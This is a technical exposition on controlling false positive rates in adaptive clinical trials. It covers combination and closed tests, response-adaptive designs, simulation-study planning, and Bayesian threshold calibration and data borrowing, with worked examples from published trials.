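The conditional error principle applies even if the original plan included no adaptation or interim analysis. It can therefore preserve control of the error rate when something unexpected leads to a design change, although a regulator may still object to the unplanned change. The conditional error can be difficult to calculate. According to *Conditional Power and Friends* (2020), the principle can be hard to extend to trials with nuisance parameters, because the conditional error may then depend on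 their unknown values.

Planners can also choose a conditional error for every possible interim result, as long as the average is 2.5%. The null region includes harmful drugs as well as useless ones, so the error limit must hold for both. With the inverse normal test, a harmful drug tends to get worse results in both stages, so the error rate is highest when the drug makes no difference. This reasoning fails if the conditional error is ever higher after a worse interim result. *Optimal monotone conditional error functions* (2024) gives an example of a function that minimises the expected sample size but has this flaw. Its error rate stayed within the 5% limit for a useless treatment but clearly exceeded it for a harmful one.

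### Claims about several treatments

For trials that drop a dose, statisticians combine these tests with the closure principle. With two doses, the three null hypotheses are that the high dose doesn't work, that the low dose doesn't work, and that neither works. Statisticians may declare the high dose effective only if they reject both "the high dose doesn't work" and "neither works", each at the 2.5% level.

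This gives strong control because, whichever doses don't work, one of these hypotheses describes exactly those doses. Any false claim requires rejecting that hypothesis, which happens at most 2.5% of the time.

Suppose the first stage gives p-values of 0.04 for the high dose and 0.30 for the low dose, and the committee drops the low dose. The second stage gives 0.01 for the high dose. To test the hypothesis that the high dose doesn't work, the statisticians combine 0.04 and 0.01 with equal weights and get a z-score of 2.88. They also test the hypothesis that neither dose works. Here the first-stage p-value has to account for testing two doses, so they double 0.04 to 0.08, combine it with 0.01 and get 2.64. Both z-scores exceed 1.96, so the trial can declare the high dose effective. The committee could have dropped either dose for any reason without invalidating the test.

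König and Posch describe a sponsor that planned to test three doses of a drug for diabetic kidney disease, keep two after an interim analysis, and correct for testing only those two. EMA's advisers didn't accept the method, because the trial would start with three hypotheses. They suggested closed combination tests or a related method based on conditional error. Graf and colleagues discuss a lung drug trial that used a simpler method. It started with four doses, kept two, and applied a deliberately cautious Bonferroni correction, which is valid only because the trial fixed its sample sizes in advance.

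### Response-adaptive trials

If the allocation changes after every patient, the trial no longer has two separate stages. *Familywise error control in multi-armed response-adaptive trials* (Robertson and Wason, 2018) simulates such a trial, in which the ordinary test performs badly. Sixty patients receive the control and 60 receive one of two treatments. After the first few patients, each new patient in the treatment group gets treatment 1 as long as its average outcome is no more than half a standard deviation above zero, the true average on control. Once the average is higher than that, new patients in the group get treatment 2, so treatment 1 stops receiving patients just when chance has raised its average.

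When treatment 1 didn't work but treatment 2 did, the ordinary one-sided 5% test gave a false positive for treatment 1 10.4% of the time. When neither treatment worked, the familywise error rate was 7.0% even after a Bonferroni correction, because the correction guarantees control of that rate only if each test stays within its share of the permitted error.

Robertson and Wason point out that nobody would use this allocation rule in practice. They also simulated a more realistic Bayesian scheme, which gradually shifts patients towards the treatment more likely to be better. The ordinary test's false positive rate stayed within 5% in every scenario, but they simulated only a handful.

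Their own test, which comes with a proof, starts from an imaginary trial with a fixed allocation sequence and treats each real allocation as a change to that sequence. After each change, it adjusts the weights of the remaining observations so that the final statistic keeps the same normal distribution. In effect, it applies the idea behind the combination test one patient at a time.

How much this reduces power depends on the allocation rule. With the extreme rule, the chance of detecting the treatment that worked fell from 64% to 28%. Both figures are for versions that use the Holm method, a refinement of Bonferroni. With the Bayesian scheme, power fell by at most 1.9 percentage points.

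The proof assumes normally distributed outcomes with a known variance. In the patient-by-patient version, the allocation also can't depend on the control group's results. The proof covers treatments that make no difference, and it also covers harmful ones if the treatment weights are positive, as they were in every scenario Robertson and Wason tried.

A sponsor can avoid much of this by changing the allocation only once or a few times. ICH describes this approach, with a combination test across the stages, as controlling the error rate. It also deals with time trends, because allocation stays constant within each stage and the test compares patients who enrolled during the same period.

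### Anytime-valid tests

Anytime-valid tests let the investigators check the data after every patient and stop whenever they like. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each outcome at odds that are fair if the drug does nothing. If the drug does nothing, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%, however the gambler bets. So the trial can declare success as soon as the gambler has $40.

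This freedom reduces power. Suppose a trial with normally distributed outcomes and a known variance has 90% power with a single final test. If the investigators instead use bets optimized for the planned effect and check after every pair of patients, power falls to about 80% at the same maximum size. The five-look design above kept its 90% power by adding six patients per group.

Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) also argue, in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, that anytime-valid methods are often underpowered because they protect against every possible design rather than the one the experimenter used. Exact versions also need known limits on how widely outcomes can vary, while the more powerful versions are valid only for large samples. For a drug trial whose committee meets twice a year, giving up power to be able to stop on any day is probably a waste.

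### Where the assumptions fail

| Method | What may change | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Group sequential boundaries | Stopping time | Normal test statistics, independent increments, timing unrelated to the effect |
| Combination test | Anything between stages | Fixed weights; a second-stage p-value that is valid whatever happened in the first |
| Conditional error | Anything, at any time | A known conditional error under the original plan |
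| Closed testing | Which treatments continue | A valid test of every combination of null hypotheses |
| Robertson and Wason's test | Allocation | Normal outcomes, known variance |
| Anytime-valid test | Stopping time and allocation | Known limits on the outcomes' variability, or large samples |

Small trials cause problems because statisticians have to estimate the variance. Suppose they estimate it at an interim analysis and use the estimate to set the final sample size. If the estimate is too low by chance, the trial stays small, and the low estimate carries over into the final test and exaggerates the result. Lancaster University's *Sample size reassessment* reproduces Kieser and Friede's figures for a nominal false positive rate of 2.5%. The actual rate could reach 3.4% with 10 patients in the first stage and 2.9% with 20, but only 2.55% with 180.

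Hiding the treatment labels helps control the false positive rate but doesn't always keep it at the nominal level. *Some Notes on Blinded Sample Size Re-Estimation* (2013) includes a constructed example in which a test with a nominal error rate of 5% has an actual rate of 5.4%, and a simulation in which the rate was 5.08% with only two observations before the review. The concern is greater if the people choosing the sample size also see a second outcome that the drug does affect. Żebrowska, Posch and Magirr (2015) show in *Maximum type I error rate inflation from sample size reassessment* that this can raise the error rate even when the labels are hidden. For example, if the drug lowers blood pressure, the readings give clues about who is taking it.

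A combination test avoids the variance problem if the outcomes are normal and each stage has its own t-test, since a t-test accounts exactly for estimating the variance. For outcomes such as response or no response, the usual p-values are only approximate in small samples, so the guarantee on the false positive rate is approximate too.

Survival trials are a bigger problem because their stages share patients. Step 4 of the combination test fails if the committee has seen other data on patients who are still alive. These trials are also common. König and Posch counted 59 adaptive trial proposals in requests for EMA's advice between 2007 and 2012, and about half had a time-to-event endpoint.

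The usual remedy is to define the stages by enrolment date and fix the first group's follow-up in advance. The test may then have to ignore some deaths, as in a trial simulated in *Adaptive Survival Trials* (Magirr, Jaki and colleagues, 2014). The committee raised the target from 248 deaths to 350, and the valid test had to ignore 48 of the 350 deaths. The trial failed with a test statistic of 1.88, although the survival curves had clearly separated. The ignored deaths came from the patients with the longest follow-up, so the test left out the evidence on long-term survival.

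Including those deaths can raise the error rate. For a nominal 2.5%, Magirr and colleagues calculate upper bounds of 4.0% for a trial that enrols slowly and 6.6% for one that enrols quickly. They propose a test that uses all the deaths but has a higher threshold. In the simulated trial, the threshold was 2.41 and the statistic was 2.69, so the drug succeeded. But the sponsor must commit to the higher threshold at the start, and the test loses power if the trial then ends as planned. Alternatively, ICH suggests aiming for the larger number of deaths from the beginning and allowing the trial to stop early, which makes it an ordinary group sequential design.

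### Choosing between proof and simulation

The choice depends first on whether the committee may depart from its rule. If it may, the sponsor needs a theorem that holds for any rule, because nobody can simulate a judgement the committee hasn't made yet. The sponsor then usually uses a combination test or the conditional error principle, with closed testing if there are several treatments.

If the committee must follow a fixed rule, the sponsor should still use a theorem for the false positive rate wherever one applies, and simulate only power, expected sample size and bias. If the theorem holds only for large samples and the trial is small, the sponsor should also simulate the false positive rate at the planned sample size. These simulations should include the values of the nuisance parameters where the approximation is likely to be worst, such as very low response rates.

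If no theorem applies, the sponsor should first try to change the design until one does, for example by adapting at two interim analyses instead of after every patient. It can then compare the two versions' power. If the provable version loses only two percentage points of power, it is probably worth choosing, since the sponsor no longer has to persuade a regulator that its simulations covered enough of the null region. If it loses half the power, simulation is the better option, and the sponsor should expect to give the additional justification ICH asks for.

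## Planning and running a simulation study

When no theorem covers a design, the sponsor has to simulate it. The sponsor must write a model that generates patients' data, code the decision rules, choose the null scenarios, choose ranges for the nuisance parameters, set the number of runs, run the simulations, summarise the results, and archive the code and seeds. Most teams repeat these steps. *The Paediatric Intensive Care Adaptive Platform Trial (PIVOTAL)* describes how the planners of a platform trial in children's intensive care showed each batch of results to the investigators, changed the design and simulated again. FDA (2020) suggests that sponsors use the end-of-phase 2 meeting to discuss the scenarios with the agency, along with assumptions such as the enrolment rate and the control group's likely outcomes.

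Two published tutorials with full code show the steps involved. *A practical guide to simulation for an adaptive trial design* (Jayawardana, Dymock and colleagues, 2025) adds a hypothetical interim analysis to PIMS, a completed trial of two intravenous fluids for children in hospital. The outcome is hyponatraemia, a low level of sodium in the blood. The modified trial enrols up to 584 children, analyses the data after 20 cases, and stops for success if the p-value is below 0.005. Otherwise, it needs a p-value of 0.045 or less at the final analysis to succeed.

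*Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials* (Granholm, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a much more flexible, hypothetical trial. The trial compares three treatments by mortality, with no designated control. It analyses the data after 500 patients and then after every 250 more, up to 10,000. Each analysis calculates the probability that each treatment is the best. The trial drops a treatment when this probability falls below about 1% and declares one superior when it exceeds about 99%. Meanwhile, it assigns more patients to the treatments that look better. It can also stop because the remaining treatments are practically equivalent.

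### Write the data-generating model

The model has to generate all the data the trial would have on each patient: treatment arm, enrolment date, outcome, and when the outcome becomes available. The PIMS code assigns children to the two fluids in blocks of four, spreads their enrolment dates randomly over 928 days, and draws each either-or outcome at random with a specified probability.

ICH considers a simple model adequate in many cases, for example a normal distribution with the mean and variance from earlier trials. A simple model is easy to check, and each nuisance parameter is a single number that the sponsor can vary. A more complex model is worth using if an adaptation depends on something the simple one leaves out, such as how a patient's symptoms develop between visits. The sponsor can also draw outcomes at random from the records of real patients, which preserves the irregular distributions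 of real data but ties the results to one group of patients.

Delays in outcome data need particular care. Jayawardana and colleagues assume each outcome is known immediately. It can take up to 72 hours, but that hardly matters in a trial lasting two and a half years. In the three-treatment trial, outcomes lag behind enrolment by 200 patients, so the first analysis has data on 500 patients when 700 have joined. If the trial stops there, 200 more results will still arrive and may change the conclusion, which a simulation without the lag would miss.

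If the trial tests several endpoints, the model also needs the correlation between them, which may be unknown. FDA accepts that treating the endpoints as independent can sometimes give an upper bound on the error rate, for example when the trial uses the Bonferroni or Holm correction.

### Code the decision rules

The rules will change during planning, so it helps to write the code in separate parts for randomisation, enrolment, outcomes, interim data and analysis. *Tidy simulation* (2025) recommends modular code for this reason.

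The PIMS code generates every trial up to its maximum size and then applies the stopping rules, so the planners can try ten different thresholds on the same set of trials. This doesn't work for response-adaptive randomisation, where the code has to generate patients in batches and apply the rules as it goes.

A simulated error rate holds only if the real trial follows the simulated rules. Runs that estimate the false positive rate should therefore ignore a non-binding futility rule, while those that estimate power and sample size should include it.

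Jayawardana and colleagues advise simulating and inspecting one trial first, then five or ten, and only then running thousands. Simple arithmetic catches many mistakes at this stage. For example, their table for the case where the two fluids are equally good gives day 199 as the average time of the interim analysis. But at a 10% event rate, 20 cases require about 200 children, and the 200th child should enrol around day 318. The column seems to list the number of children rather than days. This mistake doesn't affect the error rate, but it would mislead anyone planning the committee's meetings.

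The code should also reproduce a known answer. For example, a trial that tests against a critical value of 1.96 halfway through and again at the end should have a false positive rate of about 4.2%. gsDesignNB's *Group sequential design and simulation*, a guide to an R package for outcomes that can recur, makes this kind of check for power. Theory gave 90% power for its three-look design, and 3,600 simulated trials gave 89.9%.

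### Choose the null scenarios

In a trial with one treatment and one control, the main null scenarios are those in which the two have equal outcomes. A sponsor should also simulate scenarios in which the treatment does harm, unless it can show that harm always lowers the error rate.

A trial with several treatments needs to be simulated in more than the case where none of them works, as the results of Granholm and colleagues show. They ran 100,000 simulated trials with no difference between the treatments and 10,000 for each of 14 other scenarios. The last column of the table gives the percentage of trials that declared a treatment superior to all the others when it wasn't.

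| Mortality in arms A, B, C (%) | Mean sample size | Reached a conclusion (%) | Declared one arm superior (%) | Did so wrongly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *All equal* | | | | |
| 25, 25, 25 | 7,932 | 66.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| *Two equally good, one worse* | | | | |
| 25, 27.5, 25 | 6,496 | 85.2 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 25, 30, 25 | 5,304 | 97.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 25, 22.5, 22.5 | 6,239 | 87.2 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
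| 25, 20, 20 | 4,650 | 99.0 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| *One best* | | | | |
| 25, 22.5, 25 | 6,473 | 81.5 | 59.7 | 0.4 |
| 25, 20, 25 | 2,871 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 0.0 |
| 25, 27.5, 27.5 | 6,710 | 77.5 | 56.5 | 0.5 |
| 25, 22.5, 27.5 | 5,052 | 95.2 | 74.3 | 0.6 |
| 25, 30, 27.5 | 5,287 | 93.1 | 73.0 | 0.7 |
| 25, 20, 27.5 | 2,350 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| 25, 30, 22.5 | 4,716 | 96.4 | 74.6 | 0.7 |
| 25, 20, 22.5 | 4,788 | 96.7 | 75.5 | 0.6 |
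| 25, 30, 30 | 3,205 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 0.1 |
| 25, 20, 30 | 2,211 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 0.1 |

The design keeps its error rate within the 5% limit when all three treatments are equal, but the rate is about three times as high when two are equally good and the third is worse. This is probably because, when all three are equal, a treatment that does well by chance must beat both rivals to look superior. If one treatment is clearly worse, the trial soon drops it, and each of the other two has only one rival left to beat.

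Whether 14.6% is too high depends on how the claim would be used. If all three treatments are already in common use, choosing between two equally good ones by luck does patients little harm. But suppose arm A is standard care, arm B is a harmful new drug and arm C is a useless one. By symmetry, about half of the wrong claims, or 7.3% of trials, would declare the useless drug better than standard care. When both drugs are useless, one of them wrongly wins in about 3.2% of trials. Replacing one useless drug with a harmful one therefore more than doubles the chance of a false claim for a new drug.

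A multi-arm trial therefore needs at least one scenario for every combination of effective and ineffective treatments in which a false claim is possible. Three drugs and a control give seven combinations. If the design treats the drugs alike, only the number of effective drugs matters, which leaves three cases (zero, one or two). Each combination needs at least a small and a large effect for the drugs that work, because a very effective drug may leave the trial early and affect the remaining arms. The scenarios should also include harmful drugs.

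Trials that choose treatments by an early outcome also need a null scenario in which a drug improves the early outcome but not the final one. Such a drug will usually be selected, and any later success is a false positive. *A Bayesian Optimal Adaptive Clinical Trial Design for Sequentially Integrated Therapies* includes such a scenario, with better short-term survival but no gain in overall survival. The type I error simulations in *Adaptive Seamless Phase II/III Randomization Test Considering Treatment Group Selection* do not cover this case, because they give every arm the same early response rate (40%, 50% or 60%).

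### Choose ranges for the nuisance parameters

Planning with a single best guess for the control group's event rate is risky. In the PIMS example, the interim analysis comes after 20 cases. If the two fluids are equally good and 10% of children develop hyponatraemia, that is about a third of the way through the trial. At 5% it would be about two thirds of the way through, and at 20% only a sixth. Jayawardana and colleagues simulated one null scenario, with a rate of 10%. That is enough for a tutorial on a design whose properties are already known from theory, but a sponsor relying on simulation would have to simulate the other rates too.

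Cho and colleagues show that setting the threshold by simulation at a good estimate of the nuisance parameter doesn't guarantee the error rate, even in a simple design. In their example, the nuisance parameter is the average outcome. The first half of the patients join either of two arms with equal probability, and everyone after that joins whichever arm is ahead.

The usual solution is to simulate a grid of values. FDA gives the example of a cancer for which medical experts are confident that at least 75% of patients on placebo will die within two years. The sponsor might then simulate equal mortality in both arms at 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 99%. If placebo mortality in the trial turned out to be 50%, the sponsor would have to simulate again.

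The range should come from earlier trials and clinical judgement, and is better too wide than too narrow, since extra scenarios only add computing time. ICH asks for an argument that the grid points are close enough together. The best argument is monotonicity. If the error rate can only rise as mortality falls, the sponsor needs to simulate only the lowest plausible mortality. Otherwise, the sponsor can start with a coarse grid and add points wherever the rate is high or changes quickly. Even a fine grid leaves values between its points untested, and covering those values requires a proof.

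Enrolment speed and dropout belong in the grid as well, because they affect how much data each interim analysis has.

### Set the number of runs

If the true false positive rate is p and the sponsor simulates N trials, the simulated rate has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / N)

At a rate of 2.5%, this is 0.16 percentage points with 10,000 runs and 0.05 with 100,000. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. To get a margin of 0.1 points, the sponsor needs

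N = 1.96² × 0.025 × 0.975 / 0.001² ≈ 94,000

which explains why FDA and ICH both mention 100,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

Whether a sponsor needs that many runs depends on how close the design's error rate is to its limit. *Rapid evaluation and calibration of Bayesian group sequential designs via conjugate-mixture semi-simulation* (2026) includes a three-look design with an error rate of 2.28% and a limit of 2.5%. The estimated error rate would exceed the limit nearly 30% of the time with 1,000 runs, about 7% of the time with 10,000, and almost never with 100,000.

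FDA accepts 10,000 runs in some cases, for example if the grid is particularly fine and every estimate is below the limit. It says that fewer runs can generally suffice if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below the limit. At 80% power, 10,000 runs give a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, which is too small to justify redesigning a trial.

### Choose the software and run

The number of scenarios grows quickly. Seven combinations of working and useless drugs, six control rates, three enrolment speeds and three dropout rates make 378 scenarios. At 100,000 runs each, that is about 38 million simulated trials. If each trial takes a hundredth of a second to simulate, a computer with ten processors finishes overnight. If each takes ten seconds, as it may when a Bayesian analysis relies on slow random sampling, the same computer takes more than a year.

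*A Fast, Flexible Simulation Framework for Bayesian Adaptive Designs* (Couturier, Puhr and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in acute respiratory failure whose planners used a fast approximation to the Bayesian analysis, so their simulations took 20 days instead of years. Planners can also save time by running 10,000 simulations per scenario across the whole grid and 100,000 only where the rate is highest.

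These are the packages that the two PIMS and BATSS papers discuss, together with the two from the examples above:

| Software | What it can simulate |
|---|---|
| FACTS, ADDPLAN, East | Fixed and adaptive designs, through menus; commercial |
| HECT | Platform and other adaptive trials, online |
| gsDesign (R) | Group sequential designs |
| gsDesignNB (R) | Group sequential designs with recurring events |
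| rpact (R) | Confirmatory adaptive designs, including several arms and stages |
| MAMS (R), nstage (Stata) | Non-Bayesian trials with several arms and stages; nstage is for survival outcomes |
| asd (R) | Seamless designs that select a treatment and then test it |
| gsbDesign, goldilocks (R) | Bayesian trials with two arms and early stopping |
| adaptr (R) | Bayesian trials with several arms, arm dropping and response-adaptive randomisation; can't add arms or restrict enrolment to a subgroup |
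| BATSS (R) | Bayesian trials with several arms and a shared control, many outcome types and user-written rules; no delay in outcomes |

Menu-driven programs are fast and need no coding, but Couturier and colleagues point out that these programs can limit the choice of designs and make a run harder to reproduce. A script records exactly what the sponsor did. If no package fits, the sponsor has to write its own code, which can match the protocol exactly but has had no other users to find its bugs.

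FDA prefers a different random seed for each scenario, so that one unusual set of random numbers doesn't distort them all in the same way. BATSS users have to arrange this themselves, because a request for 10,000 trials uses seeds 1 to 10,000 every time unless they supply another list. Sharing seeds is useful when comparing two candidate designs, because using the same random numbers for both makes the estimated difference between them less noisy.

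### Summarise, and beware of the maximum

The highest simulated rate in the table is usually an overestimate, because random error is likely to have pushed it above the true rate for that scenario. People naturally look for it because the limit applies to the highest rate in the null region.

Suppose a design has a true rate of exactly 2.5% in each of 50 scenarios, and the sponsor simulates each scenario independently with 10,000 runs. Each estimate then has a standard error of about 0.156 percentage points. The highest of 50 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.25 on average, so the highest estimate will be about 2.5% + 2.25 × 0.156%, or 2.85%, even though no scenario exceeds the limit.

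| Runs per scenario | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) | Typical highest of 50 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 3.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 2.85% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.61% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016 | 0.03 | 2.54% |

A 95% margin for a single scenario is too narrow for a table of 50 estimates. With 10,000 runs, its upper limit is 2.81%, and there is a 72% chance that at least one of the estimates will exceed it. To keep the chance of such a false alarm at 5% for the whole table, the threshold has to be about 2.98%.

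The simplest way to check a suspicious result is to rerun that scenario with new seeds and more trials. With 100,000 new runs, the estimate will almost certainly fall between 2.4% and 2.6% if the true rate is 2.5% and the first estimate of 2.85% was bad luck, or between 2.75% and 2.95% if the true rate is 2.85%. The sponsor should report the new estimate on its own, since averaging it with the old one would bring back some of the chance error. A high estimate at only one point of the grid is more likely to be chance, because a real peak usually raises the rate at neighbouring points too.

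*Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* has a table of 144 scenarios with a nominal rate of 5%. Eleven estimates fell outside the 95% range for Monte Carlo error, ten below it and one above. If every true rate were exactly 5%, three or four estimates should have been above the range, so the single high value is no cause for concern. The ten low values suggest that the test is somewhat too strict in places.

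Chance can also hide a breach of the 2.5% limit. If the true rate at one point is 2.6%, an estimate from 10,000 runs will still fall below 2.5% about one time in four. With 100,000 runs, this happens about 2% of the time.

The sponsor should therefore decide how to judge the table before seeing it. Under a lenient rule, the design passes unless some estimate is clearly above the limit. *Design considerations for Factorial Adaptive Multi-Arm Multi-Stage (FAST) clinical trials* applies this reasoning to an estimate slightly above 5%, noting that Monte Carlo error doesn't rule out a rate of 5%. The weakness of this rule is that a design passes more easily when the sponsor simulates fewer trials.

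*StatClaim* (2026), which describes software for stating and checking a study's statistical claims, requires the upper end of the 95% confidence interval to be at or below the limit at every null point the user supplies. For a limit of 2.5%, the estimate can then be at most about 2.2% with 10,000 runs or 2.4% with 100,000. The rule needs no correction for the number of scenarios, because a design whose true rate is above the limit at any point passes at that point at most 2.5% of the time, and adding other points can't improve its chances.

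The strict rule is the better choice for a design that depends on simulation, but the design then needs a margin below the 2.5% limit. To have a 90% chance of passing at 50 independent points with 100,000 runs each, a design needs a true error rate of about 2.27% or less at every point. A sponsor that sets its thresholds to give exactly 2.5% will almost certainly fail. Neither rule covers null points that the sponsor left out. For instance, StatClaim's software estimates the familywise error rate only when every null hypothesis is true, which isn't enough to show strong control.

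Repeated redesign can mislead in a similar way. If the planners keep adjusting a threshold until the simulated rate drops below 2.5%, the last version may have passed by chance. They should simulate it again with new seeds before anyone relies on it.

The summary should give the spread of sample sizes as well as the average. In the PIMS example, if the treatment has the expected benefit, the average is 545 children, but 87% of the simulated trials run to the full 584, so a hospital that budgeted for 545 would usually run out of money.

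### Archive the code and seeds

Someone else should be able to reproduce any number in the table, so the archive should include the code, seeds and settings that go into the simulation report. It should also include the versions of all the software, since an update can change the results even with the same seed. Saving one line of results per trial takes little space and lets the team calculate new summaries later. Saving every simulated patient takes far more space, and the team can recreate them from the seeds anyway.

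Granholm and colleagues also recommend reporting the designs the planners tried and rejected. This shows a reviewer why the planners chose the final design and how many attempts it took to get a passing result.

### A recent trial: StratosPHere 2

StratosPHere 2 is a phase II trial comparing two existing drugs, hydroxychloroquine and phenylbutyrate, with placebo. Its patients have a rare form of high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, caused by genetic mutations. The trial divides them into two groups of 20, and within each group it gradually shifts assignment towards the drug that seems to work better.

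The planners didn't trust a formula because there were so few patients and the outcomes didn't follow a bell curve. *Implementing response-adaptive randomisation in stratified rare-disease trials* reports that they drew the simulated outcomes at random from those of patients on standard care in an earlier study, StratosPHere 1, and compared the arms with a Wilcoxon test, which uses only the ranking of the outcomes.

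The protocol, *StratosPHere 2*, reports 10,000 simulated trials and considers two ways the trial could end:

- If the trial drops one drug in each group and tests the other, the false positive rate is 10% and the power 80%. To get 10%, the planners set the test's nominal level at 12.7%, because the Wilcoxon test is conservative in this design.
- If the trial keeps both drugs and tests both, the overall false positive rate rises to 19%, which is what two independent tests at 10% would give (1 − 0.9²). The protocol notes that a trial with fixed, equal allocation would have the same problem.

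With fixed allocation, the simulated power was 74.8% and the false positive rate 12%, so adapting did slightly better on both.

The Monte Carlo margin on the 10% rate is about 0.6 points, which is precise enough for a phase II trial with such a loose limit. The choice of patients adds more uncertainty. All the simulated outcomes come from one small group on standard care, and if the new patients' outcomes vary more or have a different shape, the 12.7% level may no longer give a 10% error rate. Repeating the simulation with altered outcome distributions could reveal this, but adding more runs wouldn't.

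## Calibrating Bayesian designs and choosing which error to control

The planners of StratosPHere 2 adjusted their test's nominal level until the simulated false positive rate came to 10%. Planners of Bayesian trials often make the same kind of adjustment to a probability. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each size of effect is before the trial, and combines it with the trial's data to get a posterior distribution. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, gives the usual form of the success rule:

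Pr(d > a) > c

Here d is the true effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit (often zero), and c is the threshold. If c is 0.975, the trial succeeds when the posterior probability of a benefit is above 97.5%.

### Raising the threshold

In the simplest case, the outcomes are normal with a known variance and the prior is flat, so every effect size is equally plausible beforehand. The posterior distribution is then normal, centred on the observed difference, with the standard error as its standard deviation. The probability of a benefit is therefore Φ(Z), which exceeds 0.975 exactly when Z exceeds 1.96. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Bayesian rule with a flat prior is the ordinary z-test.

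Repeated looks therefore inflate its type I error rate, as they do for the ordinary test. Using the same threshold at every look is Pocock's method, so his critical values give the thresholds that bring the rate back to 2.5%.

| Equally spaced looks | False positive rate at 0.975 | Threshold that restores 2.5% | Equivalent Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.975 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 4.2% | 0.985 | 2.18 |
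| 5 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 2.41 |

For more complicated designs, the sponsor has to find the threshold by simulation:

1. Simulate many trials of a useless drug, letting each run to its maximum size.
2. In each trial, record the highest posterior probability of benefit at any look.
3. Set c to the value that only 2.5% of these maxima exceed.
4. Repeat this for the other null scenarios and keep the highest c.
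5. Simulate the final design again with new seeds, as after any redesign.

If the threshold also affects how the trial proceeds, for example by determining when an arm closes, the sponsor has to rerun the simulations at each candidate value.

Step 4 matters because raising the threshold may not lower the error rate in some null scenarios. *BOP2-ENR* (2026) describes a phase II design that can narrow its population. In one case, raising the threshold from 0.96 to 0.98 cut the error rate from 8.6% to 3.0% when both null hypotheses were true. When only one was true, the highest error rate stayed at 4.1% because it depended on a different rule in the design. A sponsor that calibrated only for the scenario where both were true would have missed that the 4.1% rate did not change.

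Some Bayesians object to calibration because the posterior distribution depends only on the data and the prior, not on the number of earlier looks. Suppose a trial with two looks ends with a 98% posterior probability of benefit. The trial fails under the calibrated rule, even though the probability of no benefit is only 2%. But that 2% depends on accepting the flat prior, and hardly anyone thinks an enormous effect is as likely as a modest one.

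A more believable prior can do some of the work. FDA suggests a sceptical prior, which makes large effects unlikely, as an alternative to changing the decision rule. Suppose the prior is centred on zero and carries as much information as a fraction f of the full trial. When a fraction t of the data is in, a 0.975 threshold requires

Z > 1.96 × √(1 + f/t)

With f = 0.16 and two equal looks, the critical values are about 2.25 and 2.11, and the overall error rate is about 2.5%. The sponsor can keep the 0.975 threshold, and the prior raises the critical value most when there are few data.

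### Why strict control cancels the gain from borrowing

A prior can also include results from earlier patients, a practice statisticians call borrowing. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) works through a trial that gives 40 children a cancer drug. The drug is of no interest if the children's response rate is 20% or lower. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults (30%) responded. The children's trial succeeds if the posterior probability that their response rate exceeds 20% is at least 0.95.

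The table shows how many children must respond under different ways of using the adult data. The last two columns follow from the binomial distribution.

| Use of the adult data | Responders needed | False positive rate | Power if 30% of children respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 4.3% | 42% |
| Each adult counts as half a child | 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
| A prior that gives the adult data a 50% chance of being relevant | 11 | 16% | 69% |
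| A weight that rises as the adults' and children's results agree | 11 | 16% | 69% |

(For the third row, the paper's text says 12 responders, but its table of posterior probabilities shows that 11 are enough.)

The sponsor can bring the error rate back below 5% by raising the threshold from 0.95 to between 0.97 and 0.99, depending on the method. In every case the trial then needs 13 responders, the same number it would need without the adult data.

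The adult results are fixed before the first child enrols, so any borrowing rule only specifies which results in children count as success. This problem has a uniformly most powerful test, meaning that no other test with the same error limit, including a borrowing rule, has higher power at any effect size.

The result holds only if the error rate treats the earlier data as fixed and a uniformly most powerful test exists. Such tests exist for one-sided questions about a single group's response rate, and for comparing two groups with normal outcomes and the same known variance. For comparing two response rates, the result holds among unbiased tests, which are at least as likely to succeed when the drug works as when it doesn't. If the earlier data count as random too, and come from the same population as the new data, borrowing can raise power under strict error control, but that amounts to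 analysing both trials as one. Trials with several looks at the data usually have no uniformly most powerful test, so the proof doesn't directly cover them.

The result also affects how sponsors should report the benefits of borrowing. Counting each adult as half a child raises power from 42% to 56%, but ignoring the adults and accepting an 8.8% error rate does the same. *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo, 2023) therefore compares the borrowing design with an ordinary test that has the same inflated error rate.

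Earlier data can still help without raising the error rate, provided the final test excludes them. *Flexible selection of a single treatment incorporating short‐term endpoint information* describes a design in which results from other trials may guide the choice of treatment at the interim analysis.

### Borrowing a control group

When a randomised trial borrows only control patients, the false positive rate depends on how well the old and new controls match. Suppose a trial has 20 patients per arm and borrows 10 earlier controls, with higher outcomes being better. Calderazzo and colleagues' formula gives these rates for a threshold of 0.975:

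| How much better today's control patients truly do than the borrowed ones | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| No difference | 1.8% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 6.9% |
| 1 standard deviation | 19% |
| 2 standard deviations | 65% |

When patients from the earlier trial match the current control arm, borrowing their data lowers the false positive rate below 2.5% and raises power against an effect of 0.8 standard deviations from 72% to 81%. But if care has improved since the earlier trial, the borrowed data make the control arm look worse than it is, and an ineffective drug can appear to work. The false positive rate approaches 100% as the gap between the two groups grows, so no fixed threshold can control it without a limit on the gap.

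Calderazzo and colleagues propose letting the threshold depend on the observed control average and capping the error rate at a level the sponsor chooses in advance. The cap has to be above 2.5%, because at exactly 2.5% the rule is never easier to pass than the ordinary test and is often harder, so it only loses power.

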